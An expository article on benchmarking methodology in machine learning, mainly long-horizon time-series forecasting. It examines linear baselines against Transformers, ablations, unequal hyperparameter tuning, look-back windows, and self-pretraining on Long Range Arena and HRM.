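Zeng and colleagues tested DLinear and two close relatives, Linear and NLinear, on nine datasets. Linear is a single linear layer, and NLinear subtracts the window's last value before the linear layer and adds it back afterwards. In most cases the best of the three had an MSE 20% to 50% below FEDformer's. The reduction was 26% to 30% on Traffic, but on ETTh1 at horizon 96 the best linear model and FEDformer were practically tied, with MSEs of 0.374 and 0.376.

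The linear models used a longer look-back window than the Transformers, 336 steps against 96. With a 96-step window, a linear layer scored 0.400 on ETTh1 at horizon 96 and lost to FEDformer, but on Exchange it scored 0.084 and still won easily. So the longer window explains only some of the wins.

### Forecasting by least squares

DLinear's split into trend and remainder turns out to add nothing to what the model can express. A moving average is itself a linear operation, so $x_{\text{trend}}=Dx$ for some fixed matrix $D$. Substituting this into the formula above gives

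$$\hat y=(W_s-W_sD+W_tD)\,x+b,$$

which is one matrix times $x$, plus a constant. In the other direction, setting $W_s=W_t=A$ turns DLinear into the plain linear model $Ax+b$. Toner and Darlow used this argument to prove that DLinear and ordinary linear regression can produce exactly the same set of forecasts. Any difference between their scores therefore comes from training.

Training by gradual updates isn't necessary for a linear model, because ordinary least squares gives the best fit to the training data directly. Let each row of $X$ contain one training window and a 1 for the constant, and let the matching row of $Y$ contain the values that followed it. If the columns of $X$ are not redundant, the weights are

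$$\hat W=(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top Y.$$

A linear model fitted by least squares has no learning rate, seed or stopping rule, so an author can't weaken it by tuning those settings carelessly, as can happen with DLinear. The main choice left is the look-back window. Toner and Darlow found that least squares beat the iteratively trained linear models in 23 of 32 combinations of dataset and horizon, though most differences were tiny. On Traffic at horizon 96, for example, least squares scored 0.385 and DLinear 0.387.

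Plain least squares does badly on some short series whose level drifts. At horizon 720, its error was 1.392 on Exchange and 0.900 on ETTh2. A common remedy is instance normalization, which subtracts each window's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and reverses both steps after forecasting. It cut the ETTh2 error by 58%, to 0.380, without changing the architecture. If a new model uses instance normalization, the linear baseline needs it too.

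### What the linear models did not refute

The success of the linear models was evidence against several particular Transformers, but it didn't show which part of them was at fault. To find out, Zeng and colleagues simplified Informer in three stages, keeping the look-back window at 96 steps. They first replaced attention with linear layers, then removed the feed-forward networks and other extras, and finally removed the embedding layers, which turn the values at each time step into a token, leaving a single linear layer. On Exchange at horizon 336, the error fell at each stage, from 1.672 to 1.498, then 1.288, then 0.301.

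They concluded that attention was unnecessary on these datasets. Replacing it lowered the error in seven of eight cases, but gave the largest improvement of the three stages in only two of them. Other parts of the model caused most of the excess error.

*A Time Series is Worth 64 Words* (Nie, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) responded with PatchTST, which keeps attention but, like DLinear, handles each variable separately. It splits each series into 16-step patches that start every 8 steps, so a 336-step window gives 42 tokens. With the same 336-step window, PatchTST had a lower MSE than DLinear in 30 of 32 cases, tied in one and lost in one. Its error was 10% lower on Traffic and 14% lower on Weather at horizon 96, but only 7% and 1% lower at horizon 720.

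PatchTST's largest gain over DLinear on the standard datasets was 37%, on ETTh2 at horizon 720, where the error fell from 0.605 to 0.379. NLinear had already reached 0.394 there with the same window, achieving 93% of that improvement. NLinear also beat the 336-step PatchTST at all four horizons on ETTh1. But PatchTST still wins 27 of 32 cases against the best of the three linear models in each, a comparison that favors the linear models.

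An experiment in the same paper is more direct evidence about attention. Nie and colleagues removed the patches, so that every time step became a token again, but still processed each variable separately. This version beat DLinear in nine of 12 cases on Weather, Traffic and Electricity, so attention over single time steps was not why the earlier models failed.

The PatchTST results table also shows that copying baselines can spread errors. It repeats figures from Zeng and colleagues for Pyraformer, another early forecasting Transformer, including a mean squared error (MSE) of 1.420 and a mean absolute error (MAE) of 2.012 on an influenza dataset. At least one of these must be wrong, because the MAE can never exceed the square root of the MSE, which here is 1.19. Readers can check a table for this in a few seconds.

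In more recent tests that included calendar information, Moretti and colleagues got an error of 0.345 for PatchTST on Traffic at horizon 96, and 0.410 for the better of two least-squares models. On Electricity, the error was 0.125 for PatchTST and 0.134 for the better least-squares model. On Weather, using a separate least-squares model for each variable gave a lower error than PatchTST, 0.144 against 0.148. The Weather variables are different physical quantities, such as temperature and humidity, so sharing weights between them may reduce accuracy.

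### Removing the credited component

Experiments like the dismantling of Informer are called ablations, in which researchers remove or replace one component, retrain the model and compare the errors. The most informative component to test is the one the paper is named after or bases its main argument on.

In iTransformer, that component is attention across variables. Moretti and colleagues replaced it with a feed-forward layer, so one series could no longer influence another's forecast. They trained both versions with three seeds at horizon 96.

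| Dataset | With attention | With feed-forward layer |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.148 | 0.149 |
| Weather | 0.171 | 0.171 |
| Traffic | 0.393 | 0.390 |
| Solar | 0.208 | 0.194 |

The difference on Electricity is about the size of the noise, and on Solar the simpler version was 7% better. On these four datasets, attention across variables can't explain any advantage iTransformer has over other models. Such attention might still help on data where one series reliably predicts another.

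*Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?* (Tan, Merrill and colleagues, 2024) applied the same kind of test to forecasters built around a language model pretrained on text. These forecasters convert a series into vectors, pass them through the language model, and convert its output into a forecast. The paper tested Time-LLM, which uses LLaMA, and CALF and OneFitsAll, which use GPT-2. Tan and colleagues retrained three versions of each, one with the language model removed, one with it replaced by a single attention layer, and one with it replaced by a single Transformer block.

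They compared the versions on 13 datasets and two metrics, or 26 cases per method. A stripped-down version came first in all 26 cases for Time-LLM, 22 for CALF and 19 for OneFitsAll. But each original competed against three stripped-down versions, so if all four were equally good, a stripped-down version would come first in about 19.5 of the 26 cases. The OneFitsAll result therefore suggests that the language model made no difference, not that it did harm.

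Tan and colleagues reran Time-LLM with the original code and settings, but their MSE was higher than the Time-LLM paper reports on all eight datasets the two papers share. The published errors are lower than those of the best stripped-down version on six of the eight. Comparing versions within one codebase is still better evidence about the language model, since a fault in the set-up would probably affect every version, but the result of 26 out of 26 may not hold in a better reproduction.

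On Weather at horizon 96, Time-LLM took 3,003 minutes to train, while the stripped-down versions took about two. Tan and colleagues also tried CALF with random starting weights instead of pretrained ones. They compared four versions in 16 cases. The version with random weights and full training did best in eight cases and the original in three, so GPT-2's pretraining on text didn't seem to help.

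Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting*, argue that these tests were too small to show the benefit. They trained one model on 55 datasets together, instead of a new model for each, and kept seven more datasets out of training. The whole collection has over 8 billion observations. In one of their two designs, which keeps GPT-2 frozen, the pretrained version had the lowest error on six of ten datasets seen in training and six of seven unseen ones. Removing the language model raised the MSE from 0.228 to 0.287 on Solar, an unseen dataset, but lowered it from 0.401 to 0.377 on Traffic, which was seen in training.

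Their Exchange result shows why every results table should include a trivial forecast such as persistence. Averaged over the four horizons, the language model lowered the MSE from 0.385 to 0.332, a gain of 14%, but the persistence scores in Zeng and colleagues average 0.344. If the test periods match, the language model mostly brought a forecast that was worse than persistence up to about the same accuracy.

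The result also depended on what replaced the pretrained language model. Qiu and colleagues found that using a frozen GPT-2 with random weights gave a higher mean absolute error than using no language model on all 17 datasets. On ETTh1, the MSE was 0.447 with pretrained weights, 0.471 with random weights and 0.438 with no language model. Someone who compared only the first two would conclude that pretraining helped, even though removing the language model gave the lowest error. A frozen random network is a weak baseline because it mainly scrambles its input.

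The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes the evidence on language models in forecasting as mixed. It also warns that researchers who change the encoder, preprocessing or tuning budget when they remove the language model are testing a different system rather than the value of pretraining.

### When components interact

An ablation measures how much a component adds to one particular set of other components. PatchTST has two main ideas, dividing the series into patches and processing each variable separately, and Nie and colleagues tested the model with both, with each one alone, and with neither. These are the MSEs on Weather at horizon 720.

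| | Variables mixed | Variables separate |
|---|---|---|
| Single time steps | 0.340 | 0.327 |
| Patches | 0.351 | 0.320 |

Adding patches lowered the error by 0.007 when the variables were separate but raised it by 0.011 when they were mixed. Some of this may be noise, but if the pattern is real, the effect of patches depends on whether the variables are separated. On Electricity at horizon 96, the two ideas hardly interacted. Separating the variables lowered the error by nearly 0.07 with or without patches, while patches lowered it by less than 0.01. Most of the gain there therefore came from separating the variables, although the paper's title refers to the patches.

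Interactions can also make a useful component look useless. Suppose a model has two components that both correct for a drifting level. Removing either one changes little because the other still corrects the drift, but removing both raises the error sharply. If researchers remove only one component at a time, neither will seem to matter. To detect this, they have to test combinations, and with $k$ optional components there are $2^k$ of them.

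In *TimeRecipe*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) broke existing forecasters into standard modules: instance normalization, splitting into trend and remainder, the kind of token, the kind of network, and whether the network works across time or across variables. They tested over 100 combinations of these modules in more than 10,000 experiments. In 92 of 102 forecasting scenarios, some combination beat the best existing model the framework covers, with an error 5.4% lower on average. Part of that margin probably comes from selection, because the lowest of 100 noisy scores will usually beat a handful of existing models even if no combination is really better.

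A module's value also depended on the data. Instance normalization helped on many of the long-term datasets but hurt on PEMS, a set of traffic records. To check whether such patterns carry over to new data, *TimeRecipe* used them to recommend three combinations of modules for an unemployment dataset outside the benchmark. Two beat PatchTST, the best existing model on that dataset, but the third had an MSE 32% higher than PatchTST's. An ablation on two or three datasets is therefore weak evidence of a module's value on others.

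Results where a stripped-down model does as well as the original are usually easier to interpret than results where it does worse. The stripped-down version often runs with settings that suit the full model, so a higher error may reflect those settings and not the missing component. If it matches the full model even with those settings, the component wasn't needed for accuracy on that data. The component may still have a practical use, such as faster training. Removing patches from PatchTST raised its error on Traffic at horizon 96 from 0.367 to 0.397 and its training time from 464 seconds to 10,040.

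## Whether the baseline was tuned as hard as the new model

A model with parts removed often runs with hyperparameters that suit the full model, which can raise its error. Baselines have the same problem when researchers tune them less than the new model.

To see how large the effect can be, take two identical models and call one of them the baseline. Suppose that randomly chosen settings give an MSE of 0.200 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.010, and that the errors follow a normal distribution. Researchers run the baseline once, but they try $n$ settings on the "new" model and keep the best. The expected error of the best setting is

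$$E_{\text{best}}(n)=0.200-0.010\,c_n,\qquad c_1=0,\quad c_5\approx 1.16,\quad c_{20}\approx 1.87,\quad c_{40}\approx 2.16.$$

With 40 trials the "new" model reaches about 0.178, an 11% gain over an exact copy of itself. Unlike a gain from a lucky seed, this one would show up again on fresh data, because the settings really are better. Most of the improvement comes early. Five trials give more than half of it, and going from 20 trials to 40 lowers the error by only 0.003. So 20 trials against 40 is a small fault in a comparison, and one trial against 20 is a serious one. (Published default settings are usually better than a random draw, at least on the data for which their authors chose them.)

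### How baselines end up with poor settings

Results copied from an earlier paper can be much worse than what a model can achieve. The Well, a 15-terabyte collection of physics simulations, came with results for the Fourier neural operator (FNO), a network that works on the frequency components of a physical field, and for TFNO, a more compact version. The Well presented these results as low-compute examples, with mostly shared settings and a limit of 12 hours per run, but later papers treated them as benchmarks.

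Pincha, Dimnaku and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset*, tuned TFNO separately for each dataset under the same 12-hour limit. They tried tens of configurations per dataset. The tuned model beat both published operator baselines on 15 of 17 tasks, even though it was given only one past state of the system and the published ones were given up to four. On the median task, the published TFNO error was 4.6 times the tuned one. On a task about the mixing of two fluids, it was more than 75 times as large. All four published baselines for that task had errors more than ten times that of always forecasting the mean, so a comparison with that forecast would have exposed the problem. Pincha and colleagues trained each chosen configuration only once, which casts doubt on the small differences but not on a factor of 4.6.

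In their search, the best batch size ranged from 1 to 64 across datasets, and the best number of frequencies ranged from 32 to 256. Default settings carried over from one dataset can therefore work poorly on another, even with the same model and code.

Some researchers try to be fair by giving every model the same "unified" settings, but any single choice of settings will suit some models better than others. Brigato and colleagues quote two rankings from the Time Series Library (TSLib), a widely used forecasting codebase, one with unified settings and one with settings searched separately for each model. With unified settings, iTransformer came first with an average MSE of 0.342, and PatchTST scored 0.373. After the separate searches, PatchTST came first with 0.305, and iTransformer scored 0.317. Tuning lowered PatchTST's error by 18% and iTransformer's by 7%, turning an 8% lead for iTransformer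 into a 4% lead for PatchTST.

The same thing can happen to a Transformer baseline in language modelling, and in either direction. *Hierarchical vs. Flat Iteration in Shared-Weight Transformers* (2026) compares a Transformer with HRM, a model that applies shared weights repeatedly in a hierarchy. With identical hyperparameters, the Transformer's loss was 0.199 lower. When each model got its own search over eight combinations of learning rate and warm-up (the number of steps over which the learning rate rises to its full value), HRM's best loss was 4.308 and the Transformer's was 4.543. HRM's median and worst losses across the eight runs were also lower than the Transformer's, so its win doesn't depend on one lucky setting, although the comparison used only one seed.

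Research on optimizers, the rules that turn errors into parameter updates, has the same problem. Papers have claimed that new optimizers train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as the standard one, AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and Ma (2025) carefully tuned both AdamW and the newer optimizers. They found that the fastest group trained models 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. They name unequal tuning as one of two reasons for the inflated claims, and warn that good settings for one optimizer may be bad for another.

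### DLinear on Weather

DLinear's often-copied score on Weather at horizon 96 improves considerably with tuning. Papers that use the unified settings, including a look-back window of 96 steps, report an MSE of 0.195 or 0.196. Brigato and colleagues ran DLinear in their own code and got 0.198 with the unified settings and 0.168 after a search, a reduction of 15.1%. Their unified result is close to the other papers' results, so they probably used the same test data, and tuning explains the difference.

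Zeng and colleagues had already reported 0.176 with a 336-step window. DLinear has little to tune apart from the window and the learning rate, so most of the improvement probably comes from the longer window.

If a new model scores 0.168, its gain is 14% over the copied figure of 0.196, 15% over a rerun of DLinear with the unified settings, and zero over the tuned DLinear. Rerunning a baseline protects against copying errors and differences in code, but not against bad settings.

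Linear models on other benchmarks may be undertuned too. *Linear Regression as a Litmus Test for Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks* reports that carefully tuned plain linear regression outperforms many deep forecasting models, including iTransformer, as well as Chronos Base, which was pretrained on many series.

### One search for every model

If poor baseline settings explain much of the reported progress in forecasting, the differences between models should shrink when all of them get the same hyperparameter search. Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2026) tested this in *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* with eight models on 14 datasets, training about 5,000 networks in the searches alone. This expanded their 2025 study of five models: DLinear, PatchTST, iTransformer, TimeMixer and TimeXer (a 2024 Transformer that applies attention both across segments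 of a series and across variables).

In the 2025 study, each search covered look-back windows from 96 to 512 steps, learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.1, widths from 16 to 512 and one to five layers. Each search had 40 trials of at most 15 passes through the data, and the software stopped unpromising trials early. Brigato and colleagues limited TimeMixer to three layers and a width of 128 because it needs so much memory, but the best settings from the original TimeMixer search were all within those limits.

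The table compares each model's results in its own paper with its results after this search. The second column gives the share of MSE comparisons that the new model won in its own paper. The average rank is over 14 datasets, and five equally good models would each average 3.

| Model | Wins reported in its own paper | Average rank after equal search | Datasets on which it beat DLinear |
|---|---|---|---|
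| DLinear | 50.0% | 3.21 | – |
| PatchTST | 87.5% | 2.93 | 8 of 14 |
| TimeMixer | 93.8% (81.2% after a search) | 3.00 | 8 of 14 |
| iTransformer | 33.3% | 2.93 | 8 of 14 |
| TimeXer | 85.7% | 2.93 | 7 of 14 |

No model wins overall. DLinear, the oldest and simplest, performs about as well as each of the other four. TimeMixer's own paper had already hinted at this, since the model's share of wins fell from 93.8% to 81.2% when a hyperparameter search replaced the unified settings. The models differ more in average error than in rank, but one dataset dominates the averages.

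Finding no champion does not mean that all the models are equally good. To compare two models, Brigato and colleagues count the datasets on which each one wins and calculate how often a fair coin would give a result at least that lopsided. With 14 datasets, a model has to win at least 12 to reach the usual 5% significance level (two-sided). A model that is really better on two thirds of all datasets would usually fall short. The test also ignores the size of each win, and four of the 14 datasets are closely related because they come from the ETT family. Still, the results rule out anything like the dominance that the original papers reported.

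Even a good search can choose a poor setting. On Exchange, TimeMixer's MSE averaged 33,705 over three seeds because at least one run failed badly, while the other four models scored between 0.70 and 0.78. Trying each setting only once doesn't show whether it is stable or just happened to work. Exchange also has a small validation set of about 760 days. At horizon 720, this yields only 41 heavily overlapping windows, so the lowest validation loss is a poor guide to the best setting.

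### The look-back window is a hyperparameter

Forecasting comparisons usually give every model the same look-back window of 96 steps, which can put a baseline at a disadvantage. Zeng and colleagues had warned that DLinear underfits with windows shorter than 336, yet later papers still fixed the window at 96 "for a fair comparison". Some comparisons don't even use the same window for every model. *Channel Dependence, Limited Lookback Windows, and the Simplicity of Datasets* (Abdelmalak, Madhusudhanan and colleagues, 2025) mentions a method, IRPA, that was tried with several window lengths while its baselines were kept at 96.

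Abdelmalak and colleagues tuned the window separately for each model, along with the learning rate, width, depth and dropout (the share of the network that training randomly switches off). They allowed windows of 96, 192, 336, 512 or 720 steps, ran 20 tuning trials for each combination of model, dataset and horizon, and averaged the results over five seeds. They also built two versions of most models, one that processes each variable separately and one that mixes information across variables.

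The two kinds of model work best with different windows. The separate versions did best with 96 steps only 11% of the time, and mostly did best with 336 or 720. The mixing versions did best with 96 or 192 steps in 55% of cases. Abdelmalak and colleagues suggest that a model restricted to one variable needs more of its past to make up for what it can't learn from the others. A fixed window of 96 favours models that mix variables, and changing it can reverse a ranking. On Weather at horizon 96, the mixing version of Crossformer (a 2023 Transformer) beat the mixing version of TimeMixer with a 96-step window but lost to it with 336 steps.

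With tuned windows, the separate version won 21 of 28 comparisons on the seven standard datasets. In three of the 28, all on Traffic, one version lost because it ran out of memory (the mixing version of PatchTST and the separate versions of Crossformer and TimeMixer). The original, separate version of PatchTST had the best average rank of the ten model versions, 2.14.

PatchTST had the lowest average error on three datasets, but for two of them, Electricity and Traffic, Abdelmalak and colleagues took its scores from the TimeMixer paper instead of running their own search. On Traffic, the scores for PatchTST and TimeMixer are identical to three decimals at all four horizons, which looks like a copying mistake. DLinear's error on Weather is 0.374 at horizon 96 but 0.210 at horizon 192. A longer horizon should be harder, so the first figure is probably wrong. With a more likely value of 0.17,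 DLinear's average on Weather would be 0.238 instead of 0.289, slightly better than PatchTST's 0.245. The summary table also gives iTransformer an error of 0.220 on Electricity, but its scores at the four horizons average 0.164. These problems affect the exact ranking but not the finding that the best window varies.

Abdelmalak and colleagues also have a reservation about the datasets. They used a Granger causality test to measure how much one variable's past helps a linear regression predict another variable, beyond what the second variable's own past provides. The test statistic is about 1 when the extra variable is useless. With 96 past values, it averaged 1.40 on the standard datasets and 88.5 on simulated chaotic systems such as a double pendulum. On six of these simulated systems, the ranking reversed. The mixing versions won 18 of 24 comparisons, and DLinear came last on five of the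 six systems, with errors 45% to 118% higher than Crossformer's. So the good results for DLinear and PatchTST after tuning are partly due to the standard datasets, such as Electricity and Weather, where one variable's past adds little to the prediction of another. Tuning the baseline makes the comparison fair on the datasets tested, but doesn't show that the ranking holds on others.

### Signs of weak tuning

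Readers can often spot a weakly tuned baseline without running anything, most easily when the paper omits the tuning budget. A paper should give the number of trials for each model, the ranges searched and the data used to choose between settings. Brigato and colleagues point out that the TSLib benchmark omits the parameters and procedure of its search, so nobody can tell whether PatchTST and iTransformer had the same chance to improve. A weak baseline is much less of a problem when the paper is open about it. Ashok, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *WHATIF-BENCH*, call their XGBoost baseline (an ensemble of decision trees) "simple, untuned". It scores 43% on their measure of skill, compared with 72.5% for the best language model, and readers know that some of the gap could come from tuning.

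Another sign is a baseline that does worse than in its own paper. For example, *CometNet* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a forecaster that builds a library of recurring patterns from a series' history and uses it to guide forecasts. The paper fixes the input window at 96 steps for all models and copies most baseline settings from TSLib scripts. On ETTh2 at horizon 720, it reports an MSE of 0.839 for DLinear, though earlier papers had reported 0.605. On Electricity at horizon 96, it reports 0.190 for PatchTST, while the TimeMixer paper had reported 0.129. CometNet scores 0.139 there, which is 27% better than 0.190 but 8% worse than 0.129.

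This check only works if both papers used the same test data. The tuned DLinear in the 2025 study by Brigato and colleagues has an average error of 0.775 on Exchange, against 0.297 in Zeng and colleagues. On ETTm2 its average error is 0.151, about half the 0.289 that Abdelmalak and colleagues found after their own search. Very poor tuning could explain the Exchange result, but better tuning is unlikely to halve the error of a linear model, so the studies probably split or scaled some of the datasets differently. When a baseline's score doesn't match a published one, the cause may be a difference like this rather than tuning.

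The last sign is that the best setting is at the edge of the search range. If the error is still falling at the largest value tried, the search hasn't found the minimum. CometNet's appendix describes a grid search meant to find the optimal configuration for every baseline. These are the MSEs at different widths.

| Model | Width 128 | Width 256 | Width 512 | Width 1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometNet | 0.396 | 0.391 | 0.394 | 0.393 |
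| PatchMLP | 0.870 | 0.709 | 0.657 | 0.591 |
| iTransformer | 0.720 | 0.663 | 0.601 | 0.631 |
| TimeMixer++ | 0.628 | 0.632 | 0.595 | 0.474 |

PatchMLP and TimeMixer++ both do best at the largest width tried, and the last doubling cut TimeMixer++'s error by 20%. In a similar table for the learning rate, iTransformer and TimeMixer++ do best at the lowest value tried, 0.0001. CometNet's error hardly changes in either table. The ranges tried were wide enough for CometNet but stopped too soon for at least two of the three baselines.

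The grid also seems to miss better settings that Wang and colleagues already had. The paper doesn't name the dataset for these tables, but it is probably ETTh1 at horizon 720, because CometNet's best score, 0.391, equals its score there in the main results. In those results, the untuned baselines score 0.528 (PatchMLP), 0.503 (iTransformer) and 0.467 (TimeMixer++), all better than the best value from the search. The main results used a width of 16 for TimeMixer++ on ETTh1, but the grid starts at 128.

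CometNet may still beat well-tuned baselines. Its 0.391 is 16% below the best of those baseline scores, and a wider search might not close the gap. On Weather, CometNet averages 0.215 over the four horizons, which is 19% below the DLinear figure in its table (0.265) and 12% below the tuned DLinear from Brigato and colleagues (0.244). But because of the signs of weak tuning, the size of the gain is unknown and probably smaller than the table shows.

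It also matters which model's best value is at the edge of its search range. In the comparison of HRM with a Transformer, HRM's best learning rate was the highest one tried. HRM still did better than the Transformer, so trying higher rates for HRM could only have increased its lead.

A good hyperparameter search is centered on the published default and tries values well above and below it. *Adaptation Circuits for Compute-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026), which proposes a method called CFT for adapting pretrained models, retuned its baselines over five learning rates, from a tenth of the published default to ten times it. It repeated the search for each training length and chose the rate on validation data. CFT still beat the best baseline by 0.7 to 1.0 points at every length. These small margins are more believable than a 30% gain over baselines run at default settings.

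### What equal tuning should mean

Equal tuning can mean the same number of trials, the same amount of compute or the same expert effort, and a baseline and a new model can match on one of these but differ greatly on the others.

The simplest way to compare tuning effort is to count trials, but an equal count favours models with few settings. Forty trials cover DLinear's window and learning rate much more densely than they cover those two plus the width and depth of a Transformer. Trials can also fail, so two models with the same count may have different numbers of working trials. *A Unified Hyperparameter Optimization Pipeline for Transformer-Based Time Series Forecasting Models* gave each of six models 20 trials per dataset from one shared search space. On Electricity, 85% of TimeMixer's trials ran out of memory and crashed, compared with 10% of Autoformer's, which left TimeMixer with three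 working trials and Autoformer with 18.

Longer look-back windows cause a similar problem. *TSPP* (2023), a benchmarking tool for forecasting, notes that a search with the same budget may not find good settings for longer windows. A poor score with a 720-step window may therefore mean either that the model can't use the extra history or that the search was too short.

Equal compute accounts for how much compute each trial uses, which suits someone choosing a model for fixed hardware, but it favours models that are fast or improve quickly. In the Electricity search above, the best Crossformer configuration took about 30 times as long as the best Non-stationary Transformer (a 2022 model). With equal compute, Crossformer, which had the lowest error of the six, might get one trial where the other got 30. Pincha and colleagues gave every run 12 hours, and in that time the chosen models made between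 4 and 596 passes through their data. Seven of the 17 were still improving when the 12 hours ended. On one dataset, extending the limit to 36 hours cut the error by a further factor of 4.7.

Which method performs better can depend on whether the comparison uses equal amounts of data or equal training time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) tested a newer optimizer, Muon, on four tasks. Muon gave better results than the competing optimizers on all four when each was trained on the same amount of data, but at equal training time the ranking depended on factors including model size and implementation. The paper recommends reporting both comparisons and giving each method equal opportunities for tuning.

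Expert effort is the hardest to equalize and probably the most unequal, because inventors may have spent months getting to know their own model, and trial counts don't include that time. Expert knowledge can help a baseline too, but few authors will hire an expert to improve a model they hope to beat. In *TSPP*, the best XGBoost configuration came from a Kaggle Grandmaster, a top-ranked competitor in data science contests, who built it by hand and used a much longer look-back window than the other models had.

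The most convincing way to compare architectures is to tune each model until further trials stop lowering its validation error, and to plot the best error so far against the number of trials and the compute used. Readers can then compare the models at whatever budget they care about. If that takes too much compute, authors can at least tune each model until it matches or beats the result in its original paper. BasicTS+, a forecasting benchmark that Brigato and colleagues describe, does this by adjusting the learning rate and batch size. An author who can't match a baseline's published score on the same data can't yet claim that a new model beats it.

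## Whether the Transformer received the same training and compute

A Transformer baseline can match its published score and still fall far short of what it could do, because whoever published that score may have trained the model badly or with too little compute. Searching over learning rates and widths won't reveal this, since it doesn't change how the model is pretrained without labels, how many times it processes each input, or how much data it gets.

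### Long Range Arena

Long Range Arena, which Tay and colleagues introduced in 2020, is a set of six classification tasks with long inputs. The Transformer did so badly on them that later papers cited its scores as a reason to invent new architectures, including S4, a state space model. The accuracies below are for models that started from random weights and learned only from the labels.

| Task | What the model has to judge | Input length | Transformer | S4 |
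|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | The value of a nested list of operations | 2,000 | 36.4% | 59.6% |
| Text | Whether a film review is positive, read by character | 2,048 | 64.3% | 86.8% |
| Retrieval | Whether two documents are related, read by character | 2 × 4,000 | 57.5% | 90.9% |
| Image | What a small picture shows, read by pixel | 1,024 | 42.4% | 88.7% |
| Pathfinder | Whether a line connects two points, read by pixel | 1,024 | 71.4% | 94.2% |
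| PathX | The same in a larger picture | 16,384 | chance | 96.4% |

A state space model reads its input $u$ one element at a time and keeps a running summary $x$, from which it computes an output $y$:

$$x_n=Ax_{n-1}+Bu_n,\qquad y_n=Cx_n.$$

Substituting the first equation into itself shows that an input from $k$ steps back reaches the output with weight $CA^kB$. If $A$ were the number 0.9, an input from 1,000 steps back would keep about $10^{-46}$ of its original weight. With 0.999, it would keep 37%. S4 starts from a specially derived $A$ that makes old inputs fade slowly, so it has a long memory before training begins. A Transformer has to learn from the labels which of several thousand positions matter.

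*Never Train from Scratch* (Amos, Berant and Gupta, 2023) gave both models another way to learn this. Each model was first trained to fill in hidden parts of the training inputs, then fine-tuned on the labels. The hidden parts were half the pixels in the image tasks, 15% of the characters in the text tasks and 10% of the symbols in ListOps. This self-pretraining uses only the task's own training set, so neither model gets extra data, but it gives them far more to learn from. In Text, the 25,000 training reviews provide only 25,000 labels, but up to 7.7 million hidden characters per pass.

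| Average over the six tasks | From random weights | After self-pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, original configuration | 53.7% | 81.3% |
| Transformer, improved configuration | 74.3% | 86.2% |
| S4 | 86.1% | 86.9% |

(Amos and colleagues print 86.75% for the last entry, but their six scores average 86.93%.)

Improving the Transformer's configuration and adding pretraining together cut S4's lead from 32.4 points to 0.7. Pretraining's share of that drop depends on which change is made first. If the configuration is improved first, the lead falls to 11.8 points, and pretraining then removes another 11.1. If pretraining comes first, it removes 26.8. The opening chart in Amos and colleagues' 2025 extended abstract compares 53.6% with 86.2% and labels the bars only as trained from scratch and self-pretrained, so both changes appear as the effect of pretraining.

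The improved configuration is mostly a larger model, and it uses rotary embeddings, a newer way of encoding position. But on Text it has the same width and depth as the original, and it scored 79.1% when trained from random weights, compared with 64.3% in 2020. So the 2020 figure was low even for a model of that size without pretraining.

Pretraining takes extra compute, which could have explained the gain. Amos and colleagues therefore also fixed the total number of passes through the data and used some of them for pretraining. With 40% of the passes used for pretraining, the Transformer's accuracy on Image rose from 75.0% to 85.0%, while S4 stayed just below 88%. On Text, the Transformer rose from 79.1% to 90.6% and overtook S4, which reached 89.1%. Training for longer from random weights wouldn't have produced these gains, since most of those runs had already fitted the training data and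 stopped improving on the validation data.

The near-tie doesn't extend to every size or dataset. On Image, pretrained S4 beat the pretrained Transformer by 9 points with 100,000 parameters and by 2 points with 10 million. On Speech Commands, where the model must recognize one of 35 words from 16,000 audio samples, S4 led by about 9 points both before and after pretraining when the models could use only earlier samples. When they could use both earlier and later samples, pretraining cut S4's lead from 9 points to 5. To save computation, Amos and colleagues restricted the Transformer's attention to neighbouring blocks on these inputs, which may have lowered its accuracy. On a version of PathX with 65,536 pixels, pretrained S4 reached 87%, but the Transformer needed too much compute for them to run it.

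S4 is plainly better than the Transformer at learning long-range structure from labels alone, which is arguably a real advantage. But later papers concluded more broadly that Transformers are bad at long sequences, and the from-scratch scores don't support that.

The training procedure also changes which parts of S4 seem necessary. On four of the tasks, a much simpler linear recurrent model trained from its recommended starting values averaged 77.3%, against 82.9% for S4. After self-pretraining, the two scored 83.4% and 84.5%. From an ablation without pretraining, a reader would have attributed the 5.6-point gap to S4's more elaborate design, although a different training procedure can close most of that gap.

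### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In Long Range Arena, the Transformer lacked a training stage. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) came with a whole training and prediction procedure that an ordinary Transformer could also use. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a network with two modules, a slow one for planning and a fast one for details, which update each other in turn. An outer loop feeds the result back into the network up to 16 times to refine the answer. With only 27 million parameters, HRM scored 41% on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1. In each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid.

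ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, analyzed HRM in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM scored 32% on a hidden set of 100 tasks. ARC Prize considered the drop from the reported score to be on the high side of normal, but not a sign of overfitting. To explain what seemed to be a real result, its researchers then changed one part of the procedure at a time.

| Change | Effect on the public evaluation score |
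|---|---|
| Put an ordinary 27-million-parameter Transformer in place of the two modules | About 5 points lower at most |
| Allow one refinement instead of none | 13 points higher |
| Allow 8 rounds of the loop instead of 1 | Doubles |
| Make 300 altered copies of each task instead of 1,000 | Almost none |
| Make 30 copies | Within 4% of the best |
| Train only on the evaluation tasks' own examples | 31% instead of 41% |

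HRM trains on rotated, reflected and recoloured copies of the puzzles (data augmentation). At test time, it solves every copy of a puzzle and takes a majority vote. Training on many copies mattered more than having many votes.

The loop also helped mostly during training. A model trained with up to 16 rounds but limited to one at test time scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with only one. A Transformer baseline without the loop would therefore have scored many points lower for a reason unrelated to hierarchy.

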